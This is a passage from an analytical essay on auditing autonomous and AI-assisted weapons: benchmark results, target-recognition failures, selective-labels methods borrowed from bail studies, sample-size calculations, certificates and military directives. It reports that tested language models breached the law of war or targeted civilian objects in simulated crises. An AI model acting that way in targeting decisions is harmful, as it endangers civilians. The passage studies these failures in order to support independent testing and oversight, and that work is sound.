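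Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to combat conditions in *WARBENCH*. They tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, each annotated by two legal experts. They removed 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the tactical information, added contradictory intelligence and imposed time limits. Performance fell sharply as they removed more information. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, while small models meant for portable hardware broke it, at worst, nearly 70 per cent of the times they could have. Asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced violations.

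Li and colleagues also found severe losses when they compressed models to 4-bit precision, which stores each number more coarsely so that the model fits on a small computer. An auditor who tests the full model in a data centre has therefore not tested the compressed version in the weapon. Replaying a decision on "the exact version" of the model also requires using the same compression.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. All three models targeted civilian objects, at rates ranging from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent of cases. The study is presented as a proof of concept, and newer systems have since overtaken these models. Its results don't show how current models would behave, but they are a reason to run the same simulations on them.

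The main scores in *ARMOR 2025* and *WARBENCH* cover correctness, refusals, legal compliance and speed, but not repeatability. An auditor could easily test repeatability by giving the model each encounter ten times in identical words, ten times in different words with the same meaning, and ten times with some of the information missing. Variation when the words are identical suggests that the computation itself is inconsistent. Variation when the wording changes suggests sensitivity to wording, and still greater variation when information is missing suggests sensitivity to incomplete information.

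### Recognising targets, and DARPA's attempt to grade difficulty

Software that recognises targets in images can fail badly when conditions change. Bloomberg News reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Snow alone therefore cut Maven's accuracy by at least 30 percentage points, though these figures predate the version that US forces used in the Iran war.

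A change of viewpoint can similarly reduce accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program that looked for missiles and seemed to be right about 90 per cent of the time. When engineers gave it images from a different sensor at a steeper angle, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. He said it still gave its answers with high confidence. For an automated rule set, that is worse than an answer of "unknown", because a confidence threshold would let the errors through.

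Simple tricks can be enough to deceive a machine. Paul Scharre describes an exercise in which engineers spent several days training a DARPA robot to detect Marines, who then tried to reach it undetected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and all of them succeeded. A human sentry would probably have noticed the box moving. To find such weaknesses, testers should give inventive people time to try to fool the machine and a reward for succeeding, since engineers tend to test the tricks they have already thought of.

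DARPA's Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme, which began in 2024, aims to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it. DARPA chose seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, the software company Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Its announcements describe plans for common benchmarks and for software that generates scenarios of varying difficulty, but they contain no error rates for any weapon.

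A shared scale of difficulty would help auditors, because two systems with the same error rate may have faced very different tests. But ethical difficulty is only part of what makes an encounter hard for a machine. Holding fire on a school bus is an easy ethical decision, but a machine with snow on its camera could fail to recognize the bus and fire on it.

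## Estimating what the other decision-maker would have done

Testing a machine on hard encounters shows how often it makes mistakes, but the claim is that it makes fewer than people would in the same encounters. In war, each encounter has only one decision and one result. If a soldier holds fire and a car drives away, nobody sees what would have happened if a machine had fired in his place.

A counterfactual decision is the one another person or machine would have made in the same encounter. An auditor can often work out a machine's counterfactual decision by replaying the recorded inputs. Working out a soldier's is much harder, because a soldier who watches a recording of a machine's encounter knows he is in no danger. It is therefore more practical to estimate what a machine would have done in soldiers' encounters than the reverse.

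The auditor also has to find out whether the machine's decision would have been right, which often depends on facts nobody collected. Investigators can search the car after soldiers shoot, but if the soldiers hold fire, the driver leaves and the unit may never learn whether he was a civilian or an attacker who gave up. A panel can sometimes still label the encounter, because the reference answer depends on what the soldiers could have known at the time. But if the panel never learns who the drivers were, it cannot check whether the signs it relies on distinguish attackers from other drivers.

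Machines may also get easier encounters than soldiers do. Suppose that commanders post a machine mostly on open roads and soldiers mostly in crowded markets:

| | Machine | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters on open roads | 900 | 300 |
| Errors on open roads | 18 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Encounters in markets | 100 | 700 |
| Errors in markets | 15 (15%) | 70 (10%) |
| All errors | 33 (3.3%) | 73 (7.3%) |

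The machine's overall error rate is less than half the soldiers', yet it does worse than they do both on roads and in markets. An auditor can correct for this by comparing them separately in each place, but only for differences that someone recorded. If a commander sends soldiers wherever he has a bad feeling, the files may not show that their encounters were harder.

### Selective labels in bail courts

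Researchers have met the same difficulty in studying American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Court records show whether a released defendant came back for trial, but nobody can learn whether a jailed defendant would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) describes how human decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, so those cases are not a random sample.

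Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) give an example of how this can mislead in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Suppose gang tattoos predict trouble, and judges can see them and jail every young person who has one, but the records do not mention tattoos. An algorithm trained on the released defendants would rate young people as low risk and release the tattooed ones too.

Their data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74 per cent of them, and about 15 per cent of those released missed a court date. New York law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court. The algorithm predicted this risk from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age. Judges released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants it rated riskiest, and 56 per cent of those released missed a court date.

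This alone does not prove that the judges were wrong, since they might have put so much weight on avoiding jail that they knowingly released risky people. To distinguish mistakes from deliberate leniency, the researchers compared judges who differed in how often they released defendants. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges in the same courthouse at the same time get similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 per cent of their defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer.

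The researchers started with everyone whom the most lenient judges had released, then had the algorithm jail the riskiest until its release rate matched that of the next fifth of judges. This method, called contraction, requires no guesses about what jailed defendants would have done, because the algorithm only jails people whose later behaviour is on record. These stricter judges had 9.9 per cent fewer missed court dates than the most lenient ones. If the algorithm had chosen the same number of additional people to jail, there would have been 20.1 per cent fewer.

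An algorithm that made all the decisions would also release some people whom the judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done from the outcomes of similar defendants. They estimated that the algorithm would cut missed court dates by 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. Under the worst-case assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear, the reduction was still 58 per cent of the original estimate.

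Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions rather than predict what defendants would do. Releasing defendants in the order this model favoured gave better results than the judges achieved. The model had less information than the judges and only left out whatever made them depart from their usual pattern. This supports part of Arkin's argument, since it suggests that consistency can reduce errors even without better information. But the finding may not carry over to combat, because predicting whether someone will miss a court date is very different from seeing whether he is holding a rifle.

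Judges also differ in ways the average doesn't show. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20 per cent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. If soldiers vary in the same way, retraining or reassigning some of them might bring much of the benefit of using a machine.

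### Why few armies could copy the method

In war, outcomes are known mainly when someone fires, so the military equivalent of a lenient judge is a unit that fires readily. An auditor would take that unit's shots and work out which ones the machine would have stopped. This method suits a machine that can only veto shots, because it would never add one whose result nobody observed.

However, the method requires that units face similar encounters, and commanders try to send each unit where it will do best. A unit may fire more often because it faces more attackers. The New York comparison also had an average of 909 cases and about 13 judges for each combination of courthouse and period, and courts routinely record every missed appearance. Shifts that rotate by roster at one busy checkpoint would probably come closest to these conditions.

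Some kinds of encounter would still have no known outcomes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections fail when experts almost always make the same choice in certain cases. If no soldier ever fires at an ambulance, the shots contain no evidence about ambulances, and reweighting them cannot supply it.

One decision-maker can also be stricter than another in some kinds of cases and more lenient in others. For example, one platoon may fire more readily at cars and another at people on foot. Studies that compare judges often assume that a stricter judge is at least as strict, on average, with every kind of defendant. According to *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, this assumption can fail when judges interpret evidence differently or apply different thresholds to different people.

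### Putting bounds on the machine's errors

In shadow mode, the machine decides silently while people act, so the auditor has both decisions for every encounter. Suppose that soldiers face 1,000 encounters and fire in 200, and that investigators find 20 of those shots wrongful. The machine would have fired in 150:

| | Machine would fire | Machine would hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers fired | 120 (8 wrongful) | 80 (12 wrongful) | 200 (20 wrongful) |
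| Soldiers held | 30 (unknown) | 770 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The investigation of the soldiers' shots also establishes that 8 of the machine's 120 matching shots would have been wrongful. Nobody knows whether the machine's other 30 shots would have been. Its total is therefore between 8, if none of them would have been wrongful, and 38, if all of them would have been. The soldiers' total of 20 falls within that range, so the data don't show whether the machine would have fired fewer wrongful shots than the soldiers did.

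About 7 per cent of the machine's matching shots were wrongful, but that rate may be too low for the 30 encounters in which the soldiers held fire, because they may have noticed a child whom the camera missed. Applying the rate to those encounters would add 2 wrongful shots and give the machine a total of 10, half the soldiers' figure. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that selective labels cause more trouble when the human decision-maker has information the algorithm lacks.

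In the example, 15 per cent of the shots that the machine would have stopped were wrongful, about twice the share among those it would also have taken. A soldier's shot was therefore more likely to be wrongful when the machine would have held fire, and the same may be true of the machine's shots when soldiers would have held fire.

Following up is better than estimating, and shadow mode makes it manageable because the auditor has to investigate 30 holds instead of 800. A second patrol might stop the car farther down the road, or a drone might follow it. Someone other than the soldiers has to see the machine's decisions as they happen, so the follow-up can start before the car disappears.

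If the investigators find that at most 11 of the 30 shots would have been wrongful, the machine's total is no more than 19 and it beats the soldiers on this measure. Twelve would give a tie. The investigators need not resolve every case. If they resolve 24 and find five wrongful, the total lies between 13 and 19, so the machine still does better. If they resolve only 20 and find five wrongful, the total lies between 13 and 23, and either side could come out ahead. These comparisons ignore chance, which matters a good deal with such small numbers.

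*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) acknowledges that bounds can be too wide to support any course of action. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) suggests a cautious default of leaving the decision to people unless the algorithm would do better even in the worst case. By that standard, a machine whose wrongful shots are bounded between 8 and 38 should not replace soldiers who fired 20.

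### Counting the wrongful holds

Wrongful holds need a separate count. In the 770 encounters where the soldiers and the machine would both have held fire, they made the same errors. Nobody knows how many errors that was, but they do not affect the difference between the two, so the auditor can ignore them.

The difference depends on two other groups of encounters. In the first, the soldiers fired 68 shots that were not wrongful but that the machine would have held back. Suppose the panel finds that the rules required 40 of these shots and merely permitted the other 28. The second group is the 30 encounters in which only the machine would have fired. Suppose the rules forbade firing in 11 of them, required it in 15 and permitted it in the other four.

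The machine would then have made 40 wrongful holds that the soldiers avoided, and avoided 15 that they made, for a net result of 25 more wrongful holds and one fewer wrongful shot. The machine is the better choice only if one wrongful shot is worse than 25 wrongful holds. A force should decide how to weigh the two errors before it sees the results, because afterwards it could easily choose a weighting that favours the side it prefers.

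### What a randomised trial adds

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A computer-generated risk assessment recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation. They analysed interim data on 1,891 cases and present the results as an illustration of the method.

Their design gets around part of the selective labels problem, and it could do the same at a checkpoint. Suppose a coin toss decides, for each of 2,000 encounters, whether the soldiers receive the machine's advice. The rules will require a shot about equally often with and without advice, although nobody knows how often that is. In each group,

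required shots = shots fired when required + wrongful holds

so if advised soldiers fire in 50 encounters that require it and unadvised soldiers in only 45, the advised soldiers made about five fewer wrongful holds. The auditor can estimate this difference without knowing the number of wrongful holds in either group. Investigating the shots also gives the difference in wrongful shots. The calculation holds only if drivers cannot tell which soldiers have advice, and if what happens in one encounter does not influence the next.

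In Dane County, the algorithm's recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The algorithm never decided a case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated bounds on how well it would have done. The bounds were narrow enough to show that it would have imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did. The researchers also found that replacing the judge with a large language model would have made the decisions worse.

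The New York study tested a different algorithm in a different way, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their algorithm with judges at the same release rate. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, while the judge, deciding without it, imposed cash bail in 25 per cent. Some of the formula's extra errors may therefore reflect a stricter threshold rather than a poorer ability to tell risky defendants from safe ones.

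The same confusion can arise with weapons, because a machine that fires 150 times has fewer chances to fire wrongly than soldiers who fire 200 times. If the machine's firing threshold is adjustable, the auditor should also compare the two at the setting where they fire equally often.

With this approach, a trial can evaluate an algorithm that did not exist when the trial took place, provided that someone can compute what the algorithm would have decided. A force could use one well-recorded exercise to score several later versions of its software. If the engineers tuned the software on those records, the score will overstate how well it performs.

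### Five ways to compare machines with people

The designs below run from strongest to weakest, judged by how well each isolates the difference between machines and people, not by how closely it resembles combat.

| Design | What it identifies | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised exercise | The difference in both error rates on the encounters in the exercise | Nobody fears death, and role-players may not behave like the enemy |
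| Paired simulation | Which encounters each side gets wrong, given identical scenes | A screen shows people less than a street does |
| Shadow mode | The machine's decisions in real encounters, and bounds on its errors | Unresolved holds, and an enemy who has adapted only to soldiers |
| Before-and-after comparison | The total change after the machine arrives | Orders, reporting or enemy tactics may have changed too |
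| Expert review of incidents | How particular decisions went wrong | Hindsight, and no ordinary encounters for comparison |

A randomised exercise solves both original problems. The organisers know who is an attacker because they write the script, and assigning encounters by lot prevents anyone from giving the machine the easy ones. In a paired simulation, people and the machine face the same encounters, so neither gets an easier set by chance. Simulation also makes it cheap to run many encounters, but a machine that learned to recognise targets in the same simulator has an unfair advantage.

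A before-and-after comparison is much better with a second group of posts that do not receive a machine. Suppose that wrongful shots fall from 30 to 18 a month at posts that receive one, and from 28 to 20 at posts that do not. Something other than the machine probably reduced wrongful shots by about eight a month in both groups, so the machine accounts for about four of the 12 fewer shots at the posts that received it.

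Even that figure is wrong if attackers respond by moving to the posts without machines, because the soldiers there then face harder encounters and make more errors. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) gives a medical example of this problem, in which testing one patient changes whether another becomes ill. A force that cannot equip every post at once can draw lots to decide which posts get machines first. This takes almost no effort and randomises the comparison, although it does not stop attackers from moving.

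Like Waymo's file of fatal crashes, expert review is flawed because it covers only decisions that went wrong. Adding ordinary encounters to the cases and hiding the outcomes from reviewers would help.

### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has compared people with software in a series of exercises called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The exercises tested planning, not decisions to fire. In the second, held in Las Vegas in summer 2025, teams of people competed against teams of people and software at matching weapons to targets.

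Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. He said some of the software's options were not workable, and gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. The official account, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy* (Henley, 2025), reports that the machines produced 30 times more options than people alone, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's figures of ten and three.

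*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third exercise, held in September 2025, 97 per cent of the best software's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the plans people made. The software took less than a minute and the people took about 19 minutes.

That comparison sets the best software against typical human performance. The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Claude had cited weather as an example of where the earlier software went wrong, so the 97 per cent figure may not reflect one of the software's known weaknesses. Colonel Christopher Cannon made a much more modest claim about a battle-management experiment covered by Breaking Defense, describing the machines' errors as "on par with human error".

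Software may well be better than people at balancing fuel, routes and timing within a minute, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform at a checkpoint, where the difficulty is working out what one driver intends. An auditor building on these exercises would keep the head-to-head format, assign teams at random, and include encounters in which the correct decision is to hold fire.

### When operators defer to the machine

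Several of these designs assume that people decide independently, but people who see a recommendation may follow it. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 50 per cent. She attributes this to the protection from blame that a recommendation gives the judge if the defendant later commits a violent crime.

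An officer could have the same incentive to follow the machine's recommendation. If he follows it and kills a family, he can tell the inquiry that the system recommended firing, a defence he wouldn't have if he overruled it and was wrong. He would then be more likely to fire wrongly when the machine recommends firing, and to hold fire wrongly when it recommends holding.

Deference varies a good deal, however. In Dane County, showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by only about six percentage points. Some people react in the opposite way. The War Zone reports that a pilot in a DARPA test turned off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him. The Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust their system, and their example is a reason to expect more deference than in Dane County when time is short.

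If soldiers can see the machine's output during a shadow-mode trial, they may defer to it, which can ruin the trial. In the example with 1,000 encounters, the soldiers and the machine disagree in 110. If the soldiers deferred to the machine in half of those cases, agreement would rise from 89 to 94.5 per cent, and the machine would look more like a trained soldier without having improved. Any machine mistakes the soldiers copied would also enter the human baseline.

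Testers can measure how much crews defer to a machine by inserting wrong recommendations at random into an exercise. If crews wrongly fire in 5 per cent of encounters without advice and in 20 per cent when the machine wrongly recommends a shot, the bad advice has made them four times as likely to fire wrongly. A system that relies on human approval as a safeguard should have to pass this test.

### Whether exercises can ever be enough

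Armies already send people into combat based on how they perform in exercises, without requiring recruits to have shown a low error rate in a previous war. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron helped run DASH, said in a Department of War article that its centre tests tools "under conditions that resemble real-world battle management".

The lack of real fear in an exercise may even strengthen a result in the machine's favour. Fear probably makes soldiers fire wrongly more often, so they probably do so less often in an exercise than in combat. If a machine facing realistic smoke and jamming fires wrongly less often than calm soldiers, it should also do so less often than frightened ones.

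That argument does not apply to wrongful holds. The Dutch police officers fired sooner when suspects could shoot back, and someone who fires more readily may be less likely to hold fire against a real attacker. Calm soldiers could therefore make more wrongful holds than frightened ones. If so, the exercise would overstate how well the machine compares with soldiers in combat.

The comparison with recruits is also weaker than it looks. Commanders have long experience of how trained people behave outside training, and a recruit can usually make sense of a situation that no instructor anticipated. Software can fail on something as odd as the walking cardboard box, and an exercise may not include the tricks a real enemy would try.

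Poor exercise results can be enough reason to keep a machine out of combat, and the Patriot's test results arguably should have kept its automatic mode from being used there. But good results alone don't show that a machine would do better than soldiers at a checkpoint or in a city, because nobody knows in advance how much the exercise left out.

A period in shadow mode, in which the machine records what it would have done while soldiers make the decisions, can help show whether exercise results hold in combat. If the machine and the soldiers disagree in 11 per cent of exercise encounters but 25 per cent of real ones, the exercise left out something important, and the auditor should not apply its error rates to combat. If disagreement stays near 11 per cent for each kind of encounter, the exercise results become more credible, although the machine and the soldiers could still be making the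 same new mistakes.

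## How many tests are needed and what a certificate can vouch for

After an exercise or a period in shadow mode, someone has to decide how much to conclude from the number of errors. A record of no errors in 50 encounters does not rule out an error rate of one in 20, because a machine with that rate would get through 50 encounters without a mistake about 8 per cent of the time.

### What a run without errors proves

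Suppose a machine has probability p of firing a wrongful shot in each encounter where the rules forbid firing, and that the encounters are independent. Its chance of getting through n encounters without a wrongful shot is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000, that chance is about 5 per cent. A machine with that error rate or a worse one would get through all 3,000 at most one time in 20, so a run without a wrongful shot is good evidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians would call 1 in 1,000 the 95 per cent upper limit on this machine's error rate. As a rule of thumb, the limit after n tests without an error is 3/n.

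A mistake during testing need not end the audit, but it makes the audit longer. The table gives the approximate number of tests that would support each limit:

| Errors in the test | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The auditor has to fix the length of the test in advance and report every run. If a developer could start again after each failure, a machine with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 64 per cent chance of producing at least one clean run of 3,000 tests in 20 attempts. The developer could then publish only that run.

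A limit on wrongful holds needs its own tests, in encounters where the rules require a shot.

Whether an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the machine decides. Suppose a force has 200 machines at checkpoints and each meets 100 harmless cars a day. At that rate, they would wrongly shoot at 20 cars a day. To support a claim of less than one such shot a month, the auditor would need about 1.8 million tests without an error. At the Patriot's 2003 rate of one wrongful shot per 20,500 coalition flights, a tester would have needed about 61,000 friendly flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. Testing on that scale is practical only with recorded traffic.

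### Comparing a machine with people

Showing that a machine makes fewer errors than people requires a sample from each side. If the two error rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of encounters needed on each side is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 comes from the conventional choices of a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference where there is none and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size.

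| What the auditor wants to show | Assumed error rates | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer wrongful shots, when they are common | People 5%, machine 2% | 585 a side |
| Fewer wrongful shots, when they are rare | People 0.5%, machine 0.2% | 6,070 a side |
| Fewer errors in combat conditions | People 9%, machine 3% | 240 a side |
| A smaller stress effect | People 4% rising to 9%, machine 2% rising to 3% | 830 in each of four groups |
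| Wrongful holds at most 5 points more frequent | Both 10% | 565 a side |
| Wrongful holds at most 2 points more frequent | Both 10% | 3,530 a side |

In each of the first two rows, the machine makes two-fifths as many wrongful shots as people do. Showing this takes ten times as many encounters when the errors are a tenth as common, so it is harder to compare a machine with good soldiers than with poor ones.

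Comparing how combat stress affects the machine and people takes about 3,300 encounters in total, because the auditor has to estimate four error rates, one for the machine and one for people in both calm and combat conditions, and each estimate adds uncertainty. Testing only whether the machine makes fewer errors than people in combat takes about 480. An auditor who can run only one of these tests should choose the smaller one, which is also more useful to a commander choosing between the machine and people.

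Wrongful holds need a different kind of test, because the auditor wants to show that the machine is no worse. Failing to find a difference isn't enough, since a very small test would almost never find one. The auditor has to decide beforehand how much worse is tolerable, then test whether the data rule out anything beyond that. Lowering the limit from five extra wrongful holds per 100 to two makes the test about six times as long.

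Testing people and the machine on the same encounters can greatly reduce the number needed, but only if both tend to fail on the same ones. Suppose people err in 5 per cent of encounters and the machine in 2 per cent. If people also fail wherever the machine does, about 250 shared encounters are enough to show the difference. If their errors are unrelated, the auditor needs about 585. An auditor who doesn't know which is true should plan for the larger number.

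The human sample also has to contain enough different people. Suppose that each soldier faces 20 encounters and that the correlation between errors by the same soldier is 0.05, because some soldiers are generally quicker to fire. The sample then has to be 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, times as large. This raises the number of encounters needed from 585 to about 1,140, spread over 57 soldiers.

### When more tests add nothing

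These numbers all hold only if each test could have turned out differently. If a machine is deterministic, running the same inputs 3,000 times gives the same decision every time, so the auditor learns the result of only one test. Repeats help confirm that the machine is repeatable, but they don't lower the limit on its error rate.

Small variations can have the same weakness. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 tests from 100 scenes by producing 30 versions of each, changing the colour of the car or the position of a tree. If the machine's success depends only on the scene, this amounts to 100 tests, and a run without errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. In trials where the machine made some errors, an auditor can check whether those errors cluster by scene. If they do, the number of scenes is closer to the true size of the test.

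The limit also applies only to the mix of encounters that the auditor drew the tests from. A machine could fail every time on a kind of encounter that makes up 1 in 2,000 of that mix and still have a good chance of passing. With 3,000 tests, it would meet none of that kind about 22 per cent of the time. If an enemy then produced such encounters deliberately, the limit would no longer apply.

When a computer checks all 729 cases of a small set of written rules, the result doesn't rely on sampling and needs no confidence level. Testers can then focus the expensive trials on the sensors and recognition software.

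### Failures too rare to measure

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, described this limit for software whose goal might be less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, supporting that figure takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years.

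Butler and Finelli also examined whether testing could be reduced by having separate teams write the same program and comparing the results. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 encounters, both fail together only once in a million, provided the failures are independent. Independence is hard to justify, because different programmers may misunderstand the same difficult requirement. Testing the assumption directly would take about 3 million encounters, which is the testing that the second program was meant to avoid. A force that adds a separate checker to its rule set should therefore not multiply the two error rates in its certificate.

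Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. With 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, that would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

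Weapons are easier to test than cars in one respect. A checkpoint machine may face a difficult decision every few minutes, whereas a car can go for years without a serious crash, so testers can concentrate on the moments of decision. The two calculations show that a trial of a few thousand encounters can find frequent errors, but that a claim of one wrongful shot in a million has to rest on something other than the trial.

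### What a certificate has to name

A certificate is a signed statement that a named version of a system met stated criteria under stated conditions. If it omits one of these details, people will tend to read it as covering more than the tests did. A certificate for an imaginary checkpoint machine might contain the following:

| Item | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Software 4.2, including its learned model, compression and thresholds, identified by a hash | The force fields a smaller model that nobody tested |
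| Rules | Checkpoint order of 3 May, with the reference answers and the panel that set them | Another force applies the result to stricter rules |
| Conditions | Paved roads, daylight, clear air or light smoke, working radio | A commander uses the machine at night |
| Error limits | Wrongful shots below 0.1%, wrongful holds below 5%, with the number of tests and results for each kind of encounter | One overall figure hides a weakness |
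| Human comparison | 57 soldiers, trained on the same order within the past month | The machine beats people who did not know the rules |
| Tester | Name, employer, source of funding, and access to code and raw data | The developer marks its own work |
| Expiry | Six months, or a change in enemy tactics | Old results justify use in a different war |
| Changes that void it | Any new model, sensor, threshold or rule | Successive small updates produce an untested system |

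The tester who signs the certificate vouches that the tested encounters took place and that the machine made the stated number of errors in them. The commander who deploys the machine is better able than the tester to predict whether next month's encounters will be similar, so it would make sense for the commander to sign a separate statement that the local traffic, weather and orders match the tested conditions.

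A force can also end a certificate early because of results in the field. Suppose that a machine with a certified limit of 1 in 1,000 wrongly shoots three times in its first 500 encounters with harmless cars. If its true rate were 1 in 1,000, three or more wrongful shootings would happen only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so the force should withdraw the machine and investigate. The force can make withdrawal automatic, but this works only if it records the holds as well as the shots and finds out which shots were wrongful.

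Even a complete certificate would show only that the machine obeys one commander's checkpoint order. It would not establish who is responsible for a wrongful shot.

### Updates and systems that keep learning

A certificate for version 4.2 is no evidence about version 4.3 until somebody tests the new version. The easiest first step is to run it through the old test encounters and list every decision that changed. If none did, the old limits still hold, provided the engineers never saw those encounters. Once they have fixed a failure that an encounter exposed, that encounter is no longer a fair test of how the software handles new scenes. A developer who issues an update every two weeks would need about 78,000 new encounters a year to keep supporting a limit of 1 in 1,000.

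A force will want to exempt minor updates from retesting, so someone must decide which updates are minor. Diplomats have argued about this in Geneva, where a United Nations group of government experts has been drafting text on lethal autonomous weapons. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asks states to review any modification that has a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. In the last week of talks, Britain preferred "material" because legal reviewers know the term better, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. Neither word helps an auditor much, because nobody can tell how much a change to a neural network matters without running it. It would be safer to test every update briefly and run a full test if enough decisions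 change.

Maps and target databases are an exception to the rule that a change should void the certificate. If updating the map meant losing the certificate, a unit would have a reason to keep the old map and risk another error like the one at Minab. The certificate should instead limit the age of the data, name the people who may change it, and require a test of the updating process. For example, a tester could add a new clinic to the source data and measure how long the new entry takes to reach the weapon.

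Software that keeps learning after deployment is harder to certify because it has no fixed version. If 50 drones each learn from their own flights, they soon become 50 different systems, and a test of one is weak evidence about the others. The simplest answer is to stop the learning before deployment, collect new data, then retrain and test the model at home before sending it out again. The force would then adapt to the enemy somewhat more slowly. If it won't accept that, it could put a fixed checker around the learning part and certify only the checker. This would show that the weapon cannot fire outside a set area or at a site on the protected list, but not whether the system wrongly holds fire or misidentifies people inside the area.

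The December draft also says states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a drone from widening its search area, but the wording seems to allow it to change how it recognizes a tank, which could easily matter more for error rates.

### Reviews and directives already in force

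The oldest relevant duty is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own reviews and need not publish them. The article sets no acceptable error rate or required number of tests. The reviews concern only the law, so a weapon could pass and still break a commander's stricter rules of engagement.

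Membership in the protocol is also a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons. The United States has not joined but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Ukraine's delegate told the Geneva meeting that some states outside the protocol have effective procedures while some members have none.

US policy is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last rewritten in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and realistic testing against enemies who adapt. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Human-supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack don't need this approval, which exempts much of what Aegis and Patriot do. After a software change, testers must check that the system's safety features still work, and a change in how the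 system operates, including one caused by machine learning, can require further testing.

That is a sensible procedure, but the directive sets no maximum rate of wrongful shots and requires no comparison with soldiers, so two weapons with very different error rates could both satisfy it. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for an update to the directive, and that period ended by late September. A certificate that cites the directive should therefore give the version's date.

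Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It applies to military AI generally, not only to weapons. The ministry makes named senior officers responsible for this AI and asks teams to manage and document risks from planning through to retirement. An auditor could use these documents to find out who accepted a given risk, but they can't replace a measured error rate.

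Directives also depend on people who can test independently of the developer. In the United States, Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee realistic trials of major weapons from outside the armed services and report the results. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying the cuts would remove duplicated work. An outside office is more likely than the services' own testers, however competent, to notice gaps such as the Army's untested assumption about Patriot operators. Testing learned models also takes more encounters and more statisticians than testing fixed rules, so the workload is probably growing.

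### The Geneva talks

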